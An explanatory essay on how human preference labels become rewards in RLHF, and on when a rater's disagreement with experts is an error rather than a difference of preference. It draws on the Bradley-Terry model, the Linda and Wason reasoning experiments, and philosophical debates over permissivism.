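# When a rater's disagreement with experts is an error and when it is a difference of preference

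## How ratings become a reward, and what votes alone cannot show

Large language models are programs that generate text, and their developers train them partly on human judgments of that text. Raters, who may or may not know the subject, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Many thousands of these picks then shape how the model answers. Raters' picks often differ from an expert's. Sometimes the rater has made an error, such as misreading a number or missing a fallacy. Sometimes the rater and the expert agree on every fact but want different things from an answer. And on some questions, such as how much risk a patient should accept, people dispute whether a right answer exists. All these picks enter training in the same form, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs information beyond the picks themselves.

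### From choices to scores

The standard method for turning ratings into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. The method became widely known through InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs of answers,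 so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs.

Why pairs, when the reward model has to produce a score? Because people compare more reliably than they grade. A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and still be confident about which of two is more accurate. To get from comparisons back to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

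P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the rater is predicted to choose each answer with a probability of 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Developers train the reward model to make the choices raters actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

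The formula assumes that each answer has one hidden strength and that raters' choices are noisy readings of it. It therefore treats any disagreement between raters as noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the raters' expertise, and their disagreements about values.

In the last step the language model, which researchers call the policy, learns to produce answers with high scores. Left to chase the score alone it would drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty:

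average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The policy that does best on this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A higher-scoring answer therefore gains probability relative to a lower-scoring one, and it gains more when β is small.

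### Seventy votes to thirty

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. If p is the probability the reward model gives to A winning, training minimises −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p) for this pair, which is lowest at p = 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that probability corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so it will only approximate this gap for any one of them. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the best policy with β at 1 produces them in the ratio 7 to 3. With β at 0.1, the ratio is (7/3) to the tenth power, about 4,800 to one, so the policy almost never produces B. Actual training may not reach that optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

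Whether this is a good outcome depends on who the hundred raters were, and very different groups produce the same vote.

| The raters | Labels for A | Fitted gap | Raters who repeat their own label when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks A with probability 0.7, afresh every time | 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 70 have a settled taste for A, 30 for B | 70% | 0.85 | 100% |
| A is correct; 70 see this, 30 make the same mistake every time | 70% | 0.85 | 100% |

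The 58% is the chance of choosing A twice, 0.7 × 0.7, plus the chance of choosing B twice, 0.3 × 0.3. A second round of questions is therefore enough to identify the random raters, but it doesn't distinguish people who prefer B from people who are wrong about B.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, in general, anonymous either/or votes determine only which way a group leans and by how much. They don't determine how much of the disagreement is stable or what share of raters had no preference to begin with. The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so a better statistical model of the same votes would not help. Asking the same raters the same question again does help. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with his or her own earlier label, is the amount of disagreement due to stable differences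 between people. In every group in the table, two raters disagree 42% of the time. The random raters also contradict themselves 42% of the time, so none of their disagreement is stable, while the settled raters never contradict themselves, so all of theirs is. The subtraction is exact only if a rater's two labels are independent given that rater's outlook. Raters who remember their earlier answers and repeat them will look more settled than they are.

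Forced choice can also hide a group of raters who have no view. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer A, and the other 60 have no view but cannot decline to answer, so they choose at random. If half of the 60 choose A, the vote is again 70 to 30. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer given on the spot by someone with no settled view. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain directly reveals the size of this group, and that recovering the full breakdown of groups requires both abstention and repetition. Their experiments use synthetic data built to match the proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how common each kind of group is.

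There is little data on how consistently real raters repeat their choices, and the results vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of preferences about how assistants use what they remember of a user, repeated 75 comparisons with ten participants after three days. The participants preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the comparisons. When their original preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, or 58.6%, almost exactly the figure for the random raters in the table. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer much better. By contrast, in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, one rater judged 750 pairs of videos twice and chose the same side 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on average. If that rater was typical, about 23 of the 33 percentage points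 of disagreement between people came from stable differences. One rater and ten participants are a small sample, and neither study concerned reasoning, but the results make it hard to assume in advance that a minority vote is either noise or a firmly held view.

### Why the raters' reasons matter

Repeating a question can show that a minority's choice is stable, but someone still has to find out why. For example, raters might compare two answers about whether a healthy adult should take a screening test for a disease that one person in 100 has. The test catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm to 9% of healthy people. Answer A advises against the test and answer B recommends it. Out of 1,000 people, the test finds 9 of the 10 who are ill and alarms about 89 of the 990 who are well, so a positive result means roughly a 9% chance of disease. One rater picks B and writes that a positive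 result makes the disease 90% likely. Another picks B, correctly gives the chance as 9%, and adds that early warning is worth the risk of a false alarm. Only the first rater has made a mistake, but more votes would not reveal it, because both would pick B again.

If the experts chose A, both raters show a divergence, meaning only that their label differs from the experts' label, whatever the reason. An error is a divergence caused by a false belief, a faulty inference, inattention or a misread task. A preference difference is a stable divergence that remains when rater and experts agree on the facts, the inferences and what the task was. Agreement on the task matters because raters can also be answering different questions. When asked which answer is "better", one may judge the accuracy of the figures and another the usefulness of the advice. This is underspecification, a fault in the task,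 and it also produces stable disagreement between groups of raters.

Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a stable component may be real pluralism or "nuisance context", and that their measure cannot distinguish the two. The decision rule they build on it is less careful. It has three outcomes: treat the disagreement as noise, ask for more information, or, where stable disagreement is high and few raters lack a preference, personalise the answers. Applying the rule to the 30 raters in the table who are always wrong would mean giving them a model that shares their mistake.

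Richer votes have the same limitation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the hidden types among a mixed group of raters, while rankings of three or more answers can. But even when rankings reveal a type, they don't show whether its members have misunderstood something. To find out, developers need the raters' explanations, which are not hard to collect. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, had a box for optional notes beside each choice. Unlike votes, a written explanation is evidence of why a rater made a choice, though not proof, because the rater may have thought of it afterward.

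### What a rater can be wrong about

The rater who wrote 90% was wrong because the question had a correct answer. Normative ground truth is a fact about which answer or inference is correct or better supported, independent of what a given rater prefers. Lambert illustrates the range from preference to fact with a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish and the question of who is president of the United States. Most disputes between raters and experts fall in between, on structured reasoning tasks such as assessing an argument, applying a decision theory or weighing a clinical risk. Answers to these tasks rest on stated steps or reasons that a reader can examine one by one.

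A question may have no single right answer even when a reader can examine the steps taken to answer it. Some tasks have a checkable result, such as whether a program returns the right total. Others have an answer that is correct relative to a theory or rubric, such as which of two bets is better under expected-utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. In a third kind, such as deciding which of two business proposals is more promising, the standard itself is in dispute. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that experts judging business proposals applied different but reasonable standards, so a single stable expert standard may not exist. Standards can differ in medicine too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement between experts who tested the safety of mental-health chatbots to different clinical philosophies.

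One question can contain all of these. In the screening case, arithmetic gives the 9%, and anyone with a rule for weighing false alarms against missed cases can check whether the advice follows from it. But there is no settled standard for how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. A rater and an expert who reach opposite verdicts may have disagreed at any of these steps, and a single label for the whole answer doesn't show which.

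When a program can check the final result, developers can now train on that check instead of raters' judgments. Lambert describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest component of training, used alongside preference data. Raters' judgments therefore matter most where no program can check the result, which is also where it is hardest to establish that a rater is wrong.

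### What "misaligned" could mean

People in AI usually call a system misaligned when it does not behave as its developers or users intended. In the chain from rater to reward model, the word can describe three different faults, each of which needs a different fix.

Whether a rater's disagreement with experts is a fault depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, in which raters extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority of their own as representatives of the public. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT raters in the first role, and the company tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A rater in that role who disagrees with the designers has done the job badly, even if the designers are mistaken, while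 for a rater with independent authority, disagreement alone is not a failure.

The reward model may depart from what it was meant to measure, even when every rater is careful. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be false. A reward model can therefore predict choices well and still be a poor guide to truth. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The researchers describe their target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

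The answer key may also be wrong. An answer key is the set of labels, from any source, that a dataset's makers treat as correct. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues for suspecting the key as well as the test-takers, and notes that human judges on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If experts agree at that rate, a key taken from one of them would mark another wrong on about a fifth of the items. Retraining raters to match such a key would make the data more uniform but no more accurate.

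Which of these faults a person sees in a label that differs from the experts' depends largely on their prior view of reasoning. One view is that reasoning tasks have right answers and experts know them best, so disagreement shows a shortcoming in someone, most likely the rater. The philosopher Crispin Wright uses the term "cognitive command" for subjects where disagreement implies a shortcoming in someone, and he treats it as a mark of objectivity. A more permissive view is that careful people can reach several reasonable answers from the same facts and arguments, so a rater who disagrees with the experts may have made no error. A third view is that an answer is right or wrong only by an explicit rule, theory or rubric that the rater was asked to apply, so a rater who was given no such standard cannot be wrong.

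## The view that reasoning has right answers and experts know them best

A rater can be wrong about an argument just as they can be wrong about a sum. If every patient in a trial recovered and Mr Shaw was one of them, then Mr Shaw recovered. Probability theory imposes similar limits on degrees of belief, and rules of evidence give a survey of thousands of car owners more weight than one friend's bad experience. None of these rules depends on what a rater prefers, so people who hold this view count a departure from them as an error, and they expect a reward model trained on the error to learn it.

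People who hold this view trust experts because experts have studied the rules and know when they apply. So they think developers should correct a rater's label that differs from the experts' rather than train on it.

### The Linda problem

The best-known evidence that most people can break a simple rule of reasoning comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The two psychologists described a fictitious woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose the more probable of two statements:

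- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

85% chose the statement that she is both, which cannot be more probable. Write T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". If Linda is a bank teller, she either is or is not active in the movement, and she can't be both, so

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F)

A probability is never negative, so the last term is at least zero, and P(T and F) cannot exceed P(T). Suppose 1,000 women fit the description, 50 of them are bank tellers, and 45 of those 50 are active feminists. Then P(T) is 5% and P(T and F) is 4.5%. Even if all 50 were active feminists, the two probabilities would only be equal.

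Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well each statement fits the description and report that as its probability. When they asked another group how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category, 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. When they removed the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

The mistake can also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on if a correct bet paid $10. A bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" pays, and it also pays if Linda is a bank teller who is not a feminist. Yet 56% chose "feminist bank teller". Anyone who wants the $10 has a reason to choose "bank teller", so it's hard to describe this choice as a difference in values.

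In another of their experiments, which resembles what raters do, they asked 58 students which of two arguments was more convincing. One argued that "bank teller" is more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other argued that "feminist bank teller" is more likely because Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65% preferred the second argument, which is invalid. If those votes were training data, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the invalid argument a reward ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than the valid one. With β at 0.1, a language model that initially produced both arguments equally often would, at the optimum, produce the invalid one about 490 times as often as the valid one. Collecting more votes from similar students would make the estimated difference in reward more precise, but wouldn't correct the error.

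Experts did not always do better. When Tversky and Kahneman placed the two statements in a list of eight, 89% of undergraduates with no statistical training ranked the combination higher, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science. Training helped when participants saw the two statements side by side and rated each one. In that version, 82% of undergraduates made the mistake, compared with 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Physicians erred on questions in their own field. In one problem, they read about a woman with a blood clot in her lung and ranked her possible symptoms by probability. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

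These results are stronger evidence that right answers exist than that experts know them. Statistical training seems to help people apply the rule once they notice it is relevant, but it does not remove the intuition that misleads untrained people. An expert who labels quickly may therefore make the same mistake as an untrained rater, so developers have more reason to trust an expert who has worked through the problem.

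### Wason's four cards

The conjunction rule is part of probability theory, but people also make systematic mistakes in logic. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, which show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must a person turn over to find out whether every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other?

The answer is the A and the 7. An A without a 3 on its back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with an A on its back. The 3 is irrelevant, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose the A and the 3, or the A alone. The philosopher Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only five of 128 university students solved a version that used circles. But 22 of 24 people chose correctly when a logically identical rule required a sealed envelope to carry a fivepenny stamp.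 Most people can evidently make the inference but fail to see that the abstract puzzle requires it.

After the experimenters uncovered a card that broke the rule, some participants agreed that it made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. A difference of preference can't explain their answer, because it contradicts what they had just accepted.

### Why people depart from the rules

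The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West discuss four explanations, other than bad reasoning, for wrong answers. People may slip because of a lapse in attention or memory. They may lack the mental capacity to work the answer out. The experimenter may have applied the wrong norm, so that the supposed mistake is a reasonable answer. Or people may read the task differently and correctly answer another question. A rater may disagree with experts for the same reasons, and only some of them are the rater's fault. A wrong norm is a flaw in the answer key, and if a task has two reasonable readings, whoever wrote it left it underspecified.

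Stanovich and West compared people's scores on different reasoning tasks. People who made mistakes on one task, such as the card puzzle, were more likely to make them on others. The correlations were about .25 to .40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Random slips would not produce this pattern, so they explain only a small part of the mistakes.

They also compared reasoning with scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, which they used as a measure of mental capacity. In the table, a positive number means students with higher SAT scores gave the textbook answer more often or showed less bias.

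| Reasoning task | About 180 students | About 530 students |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a conclusion follows, when belief and logic conflict | .47 | .41 |
| Wason's cards | .39 | not tested |
| Evaluate an argument without letting prior beliefs interfere | .36 | .37 |
| Weigh statistics against a vivid personal story | .35 | .38 |
| Judge from a table of cases whether two things are related | not tested | .24 |
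| Test a hypothesis by changing one thing at a time | not tested | .22 |
| Ignore how easily things might have gone better when judging a decision | not tested | .21 |
| Judge a decision by what was known, not by how it turned out | not tested | .17 |

Limited capacity explains some of the mistakes, but not most of them. In the larger study, a combined score for the seven tasks correlated .55 with the SAT, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation between students. On each task, some students with modest SAT scores gave the textbook answer. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and concludes that intelligence offers little protection against many sources of irrational thought. A developer who hired raters by aptitude score would get somewhat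 better labels on such tasks, but the labels would still contain many errors.

Stanovich and West mainly argue that the direction of these correlations is evidence about which norm is right. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If able people also tend to give the textbook answer to a disputed problem, that supports the textbook norm. If they tend to give a different answer, psychologists should ask whether they have applied the wrong norm. On the Linda problem, the 121 students who broke the rule had SAT scores averaging 82 points below those of the 29 who followed it. On a version of the card puzzle known as the Destination Problem, the 17 students who solved it averaged 1,270 on the SAT, and the other 197 averaged 1,187. Both results count against critics who think the common answer shows a more intelligent reading of the question.

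The pattern fails on some tasks. Overconfidence in one's own knowledge has almost no relation to ability, and neither does the tendency to assume that others share one's opinions. The relation reverses on two other problems. In one, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but gives a false alarm to 5% of healthy people. Students estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true alarm and about 50 false ones, so the answer is just under 2%. But students who answered above 90% had higher ability scores than those who answered below 10%.

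The other problem concerns a cab in a night-time accident. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a 41% chance that the witness is right. Again, students who ignored the proportion of blue cabs and answered above 70% had the higher scores.

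By Stanovich and West's own reasoning, these results count against the textbook answers to both problems. The textbook answer to the cab problem is open to doubt, because a company's share of the city's cabs may differ from its share of cabs in accidents at night. But the disease problem specifies a random person, so counting the alarms shows that the able students who answered 90% were wrong. Agreement among able people is therefore evidence for a norm, but weaker than a proof.

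The argument may also be circular. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) asks whether tests of rationality measure anything distinct from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If they don't, the correlations may show only that one test of ability predicts another. Critics could also attribute part of the pattern to schooling, since the same education may teach both the textbook norms and the skills the SAT tests.

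### Answers to a different question

Critics of the Linda problem have argued most forcefully that the students misread the task. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that people work out the meaning of "probable" from context, as they do with other words. In everyday English it can mean "plausible" or "well supported by what I have just heard". Someone who has just heard a detailed description of Linda may assume the question is which statement fits it better, and "feminist bank teller" does. Other critics suggest that people take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist when it appears next to "feminist bank teller". On either reading, the students reasoned correctly and it would be a mistake to correct their labels.

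Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated both readings and tested wordings that make them harder to sustain.

| Version | Participants | Share who favoured the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement separately for probability | 119 students | 82% |
| Replace "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
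| Bet on one statement, with no mention of probability | 60 students | 56% |

The last two versions lowered the rate by nearly 30 percentage points, about a third of the original figure, so wording probably contributes to the result. But more than half of participants still made the mistake. In the physicians' version, the instructions explained that a patient could have several of the listed symptoms. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 physicians who were asked confirmed that they had read a symptom as one of possibly several, as intended, yet they had still broken the rule.

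Another bet involved neither Linda nor the word "probable". Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared when the experimenter rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it contains a higher proportion of green and so looks more typical of the die. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

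Money reduces errors in some experiments. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated the Linda problem with mild financial incentives, and significantly fewer people made the mistake than the 85% Tversky and Kahneman had reported. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often paid and attentive raters would make it.

Asking about numbers of people helps even more. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one, 65% of students gave the higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many out of 100 men, the rate fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% among students who had also estimated how many men were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think this happens because a request for a number leaves less doubt about what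 the questioner means. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Both explanations fit the drop, but a misreading of "probable" cannot explain the original 65%, because that question asked only for percentages.

Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most people who gave it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a conceptual mistake and should have known better. None of the 24 physicians they confronted defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. One student, after accepting the rule, replied, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A rater could reasonably say the same if the instructions asked only which answer is "better". Developers would need to have made clear that they wanted a judgment of correctness before treating the rater's label as an error.

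### Where the rules get their authority

Even if raters understand the question, experts could be holding them to the wrong rule. Cohen (2012) asks what makes a rule of reasoning correct in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981. Nobody can prove the basic rules of logic without relying on logic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had suggested that people justify rules by comparing them with particular inferences that seem sound. If a rule and an inference conflict, people give up whichever seems less secure, and continue until their rules and inferences agree. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

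For Cohen, the intuitions that matter in this process are those of ordinary people. Those intuitions come from their ability to reason, so a correct set of rules also describes that ability. Experiments can reveal slips, misunderstandings and ignorance of specialised mathematics, but they can't show that the ability itself is faulty. Similarly, a linguist can catch English speakers in slips of the tongue, but it makes little sense to say that they are all wrong about English grammar.

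A developer could agree with Cohen and still correct raters' labels. Cohen rejects the claim that people are systematically irrational, but he accepts that they make mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman report that students generally accepted the conjunction rule when they saw it in abstract form but broke it in the Linda problem. Cohen could say that the students' underlying ability was sound and that something in the problem misled them. A rater's label based on the same mistake would still be wrong.

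Other defenders of human rationality argue that natural selection should favour habits of inference that lead to true beliefs, since animals with true beliefs cope better with the world. Stich answers with experiments on rats. Researchers gave rats food with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided the flavour afterward, as if it had caused the illness. Food probably doesn't cause most illness in wild rats either, so the habit may usually mislead them. It can still help them survive, because a rat loses little by avoiding harmless food and may die if it eats poison. Evolution can therefore favour a habit that produces mostly false beliefs.

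Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already attacked Goodman's account in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). They objected that people can reach equilibrium on a bad rule. Many gamblers believe that after a run of reds a fair roulette wheel is more likely to land on black. A gambler might compare this rule with his judgments about particular spins and find that they agree. On Goodman's account his inference would be justified, even though past spins don't affect the next one. Stich and Nisbett concluded that justification depends on the equilibrium experts reach.

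This reply seems to make experts right by definition, since if a rule is correct because experts accept it on reflection, they can't collectively accept a wrong one. Critics pointed out that the proposal also faces the objection Stich and Nisbett had raised against Goodman, because experts could settle on a fallacy after reflection, just as gamblers can. The proposal also needs a way to identify the experts, and defining them as the people who accept the correct rules would be circular.

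People who think reasoning has right answers can treat an expert's judgment as evidence of which answer is correct, without defining the correct answer as whatever experts say. A statistician deserves more trust than most people on the Linda problem because she can prove her answer, and a rater can check the proof without trusting her. When experts can't offer a proof, they need some other claim to authority, such as a record of accurate predictions. Answer keys written by experts can also contain errors.

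### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer instead of an expert. It compares a model's final answer with a known solution, or runs code that the model has written, and might then give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the purest application of the view that reasoning has right answers, because raters' preferences have no effect on the reward. If the program rewards "bank teller" on the Linda question, and the model starts out giving both answers equally often, the best policy with β at 0.1 gives the correct answer about 22,000 times as often as the combination.

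Automatic checks work for only some of what people ask of language models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used them to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, on mathematics, programming and logic. For general questions, it used reward models trained to reflect human preferences.

Even on questions with a known solution, checking the final answer doesn't check the reasoning. A model that guesses between the two statements about Linda will be right half the time, and it gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a valid proof. Developers can ask for the proof in a formal language and have a program check each step, but someone must first translate the question into that language correctly.

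The rules also leave many questions open. Tversky and Kahneman note that people with different knowledge may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event, so there need not be one correct figure for everyone. Under the conjunction rule, Linda can't have a 5% chance of being a bank teller and an 8% chance of being a feminist bank teller, but the rule doesn't determine whether her chance of being a bank teller is 5% or 20%.

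The same limits apply to most structured reasoning tasks. A program can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but this does not show that the premises are true. It can calculate which bet has the higher expected utility once someone supplies the probabilities and values. No settled standard supplies those values for the business proposals in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* or for the decision to take a screening test.

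## The view that several answers can be reasonable

Some philosophers and AI researchers think most hard questions are like the question of Linda's exact chance of being a bank teller, in that good reasoning rules out some answers but leaves several that are reasonable. A rater and an expert can then choose different answers without either reasoning badly.

### When the evidence allows more than one conclusion

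Philosophers call this view permissivism. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defines it as the claim that a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim, whether belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or an exact degree of confidence.

Schoenfield borrows an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists who have studied the same evidence disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Some may be careless, but it is hard to believe that everyone on one side must be irrational. Jurors who hear the same testimony can also reach different verdicts after thinking carefully.

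A defender of uniqueness can reply that these people don't share their evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that jurors bring a lifetime of other experience to a trial, which may affect whom they should believe. Each juror could then be giving the only rational response to his or her own evidence. Schoenfield accepts this explanation for some disputes, but doubts that it covers palaeontologists, who work from the same books and papers. She also argues that people trust a palaeontologist over a philosopher about dinosaurs because the palaeontologist has more of the relevant evidence. If everything a person has seen might be relevant, even the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, it becomes hard to judge who has more. A developer who attributes every disagreement between raters and experts to hidden differences in evidence therefore weakens one of the reasons for trusting experts.

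Uniqueness also requires exact facts about how much evidence makes a belief rational. Suppose someone sees one black raven after another. If uniqueness is true, there is a smallest number of sightings, perhaps 28, that makes it rational to believe all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that anyone could find that number by reasoning, and general principles such as "prefer the best explanation" don't determine it. A defender of uniqueness can insist that the number exists anyway, but then has to accept a great many such facts with no explanation for any of them.

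Rosen holds that people who call a position unreasonable should be able to locate the mistake, or at least name a sound principle that the other side rejects. On a structured reasoning task, reviewers can try to do this by going through the rater's steps. In the Linda problem, they would find a bad step. If they find none in a rater's assessment of a business proposal, they have little basis for calling the assessment irrational.

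Schoenfield accepts that only one response is rational when the evidence entails a conclusion, so her permissivism doesn't cover every question. Her claim is also about rationality, not truth. An asteroid either killed the dinosaurs or it didn't, so if two palaeontologists disagree about this, one of them has a false belief even if both are equally reasonable. Similarly, a rater can reason well and still give a false label, and a reward model trained on that label will learn the falsehood. Some philosophers go further and argue that in certain disputes neither side has made a mistake, but permissivism doesn't depend on that.

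### Believing truths and avoiding errors

In *The Will to Believe* (1897), the philosopher and psychologist William James argued that people have two separate aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, and two careful people can respond differently to the same evidence because they balance these aims differently. A person could believe every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error by believing nothing, but either would mean failing completely at the other aim, so everyone else has to strike a balance. James was replying to the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who thought it wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this advice to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

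A small calculation shows how this can divide two raters. Maya and Tom read a report of a drug trial, and both conclude that there is an 80% chance the drug shortens colds. The form asks whether they accept the claim that it does. Give accepting a true claim a value of 1, accepting a false one a value of −L, and declining to accept a value of 0. If p is the probability that the claim is true, accepting it has an expected value of

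p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Maya thinks that accepting a falsehood is 7/3 times as bad as accepting a truth is good, so she accepts claims above 70%. Tom thinks it is nine times as bad, so he accepts claims only above 90%. At 80%, acceptance is worth about +0.33 to Maya and −1 to Tom. She ticks "accept" and he doesn't, although they agree about the trial and about what it shows. If their attitudes are stable, this is a preference difference.

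James allowed people more freedom in what they believe when a choice is forced and momentous. He thought that nothing forces a choice on most scientific questions, so people should wait for evidence. A rating form with no "unsure" option forces a choice, but one comparison among thousands is hardly momentous, so by James's advice developers should let raters abstain.

Maya and Tom are equally confident but differ in what they accept. Different attitudes to error might also justify different degrees of confidence. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz (2018) examines a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and is 70% confident that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding errors and is 60% confident. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable.

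Horowitz argues that this doesn't work on the standard way of measuring accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises a stated confidence x by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For someone who thinks the claim has probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

and it is lowest when x equals p. Other measures punish confident errors more severely, but those that Horowitz considers acceptable share this property, which mathematicians call strict propriety. A person who is 80% confident will expect 80% to be the most accurate figure on any of them. These measures also all recommend the same way of updating on new evidence, so if two people end up with different confidence, the cause must be the probabilities they started from.

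Measures without this property do let a person's attitude to error affect their confidence, but they have strange results. If the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the truth, someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%. That person would have to round up to certainty, and would then have trouble learning from later evidence. Horowitz also finds it incoherent to be 80% confident of a claim while regarding a different level of confidence as more accurate.

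If Horowitz is right, developers can remove disagreements like Maya and Tom's by asking for a probability instead of a verdict, because both would write 80%. Any remaining difference would have to come from their starting assumptions or from how they weighed the evidence. A permissivist would need another argument to show that both were reasonable.

### The charge of arbitrariness

The philosopher Roger White objects that if the evidence makes it equally rational to believe a claim and to reject it, choosing a side seems as arbitrary as tossing a coin. He imagines two pills, one that makes a person believe the claim and one that makes the person reject it. If either belief would be rational, taking a pill at random would be a quicker way to reach a rational belief than studying the evidence. Almost everyone thinks that studying the evidence is a better way to find the truth, but White argues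 that a permissivist, who holds that both answers can be rational, can't explain why.

Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence using what she calls epistemic standards, and that they trust their own standards to lead to the truth. A pill that changed only someone's belief might leave her with a conclusion her own standards reject, and if it changed her standards too, she would end up with ones she doesn't trust now. In both cases she has reason to refuse the pill and study the evidence. She can also accept that other people's standards are just as rational while thinking hers are more likely to be accurate.

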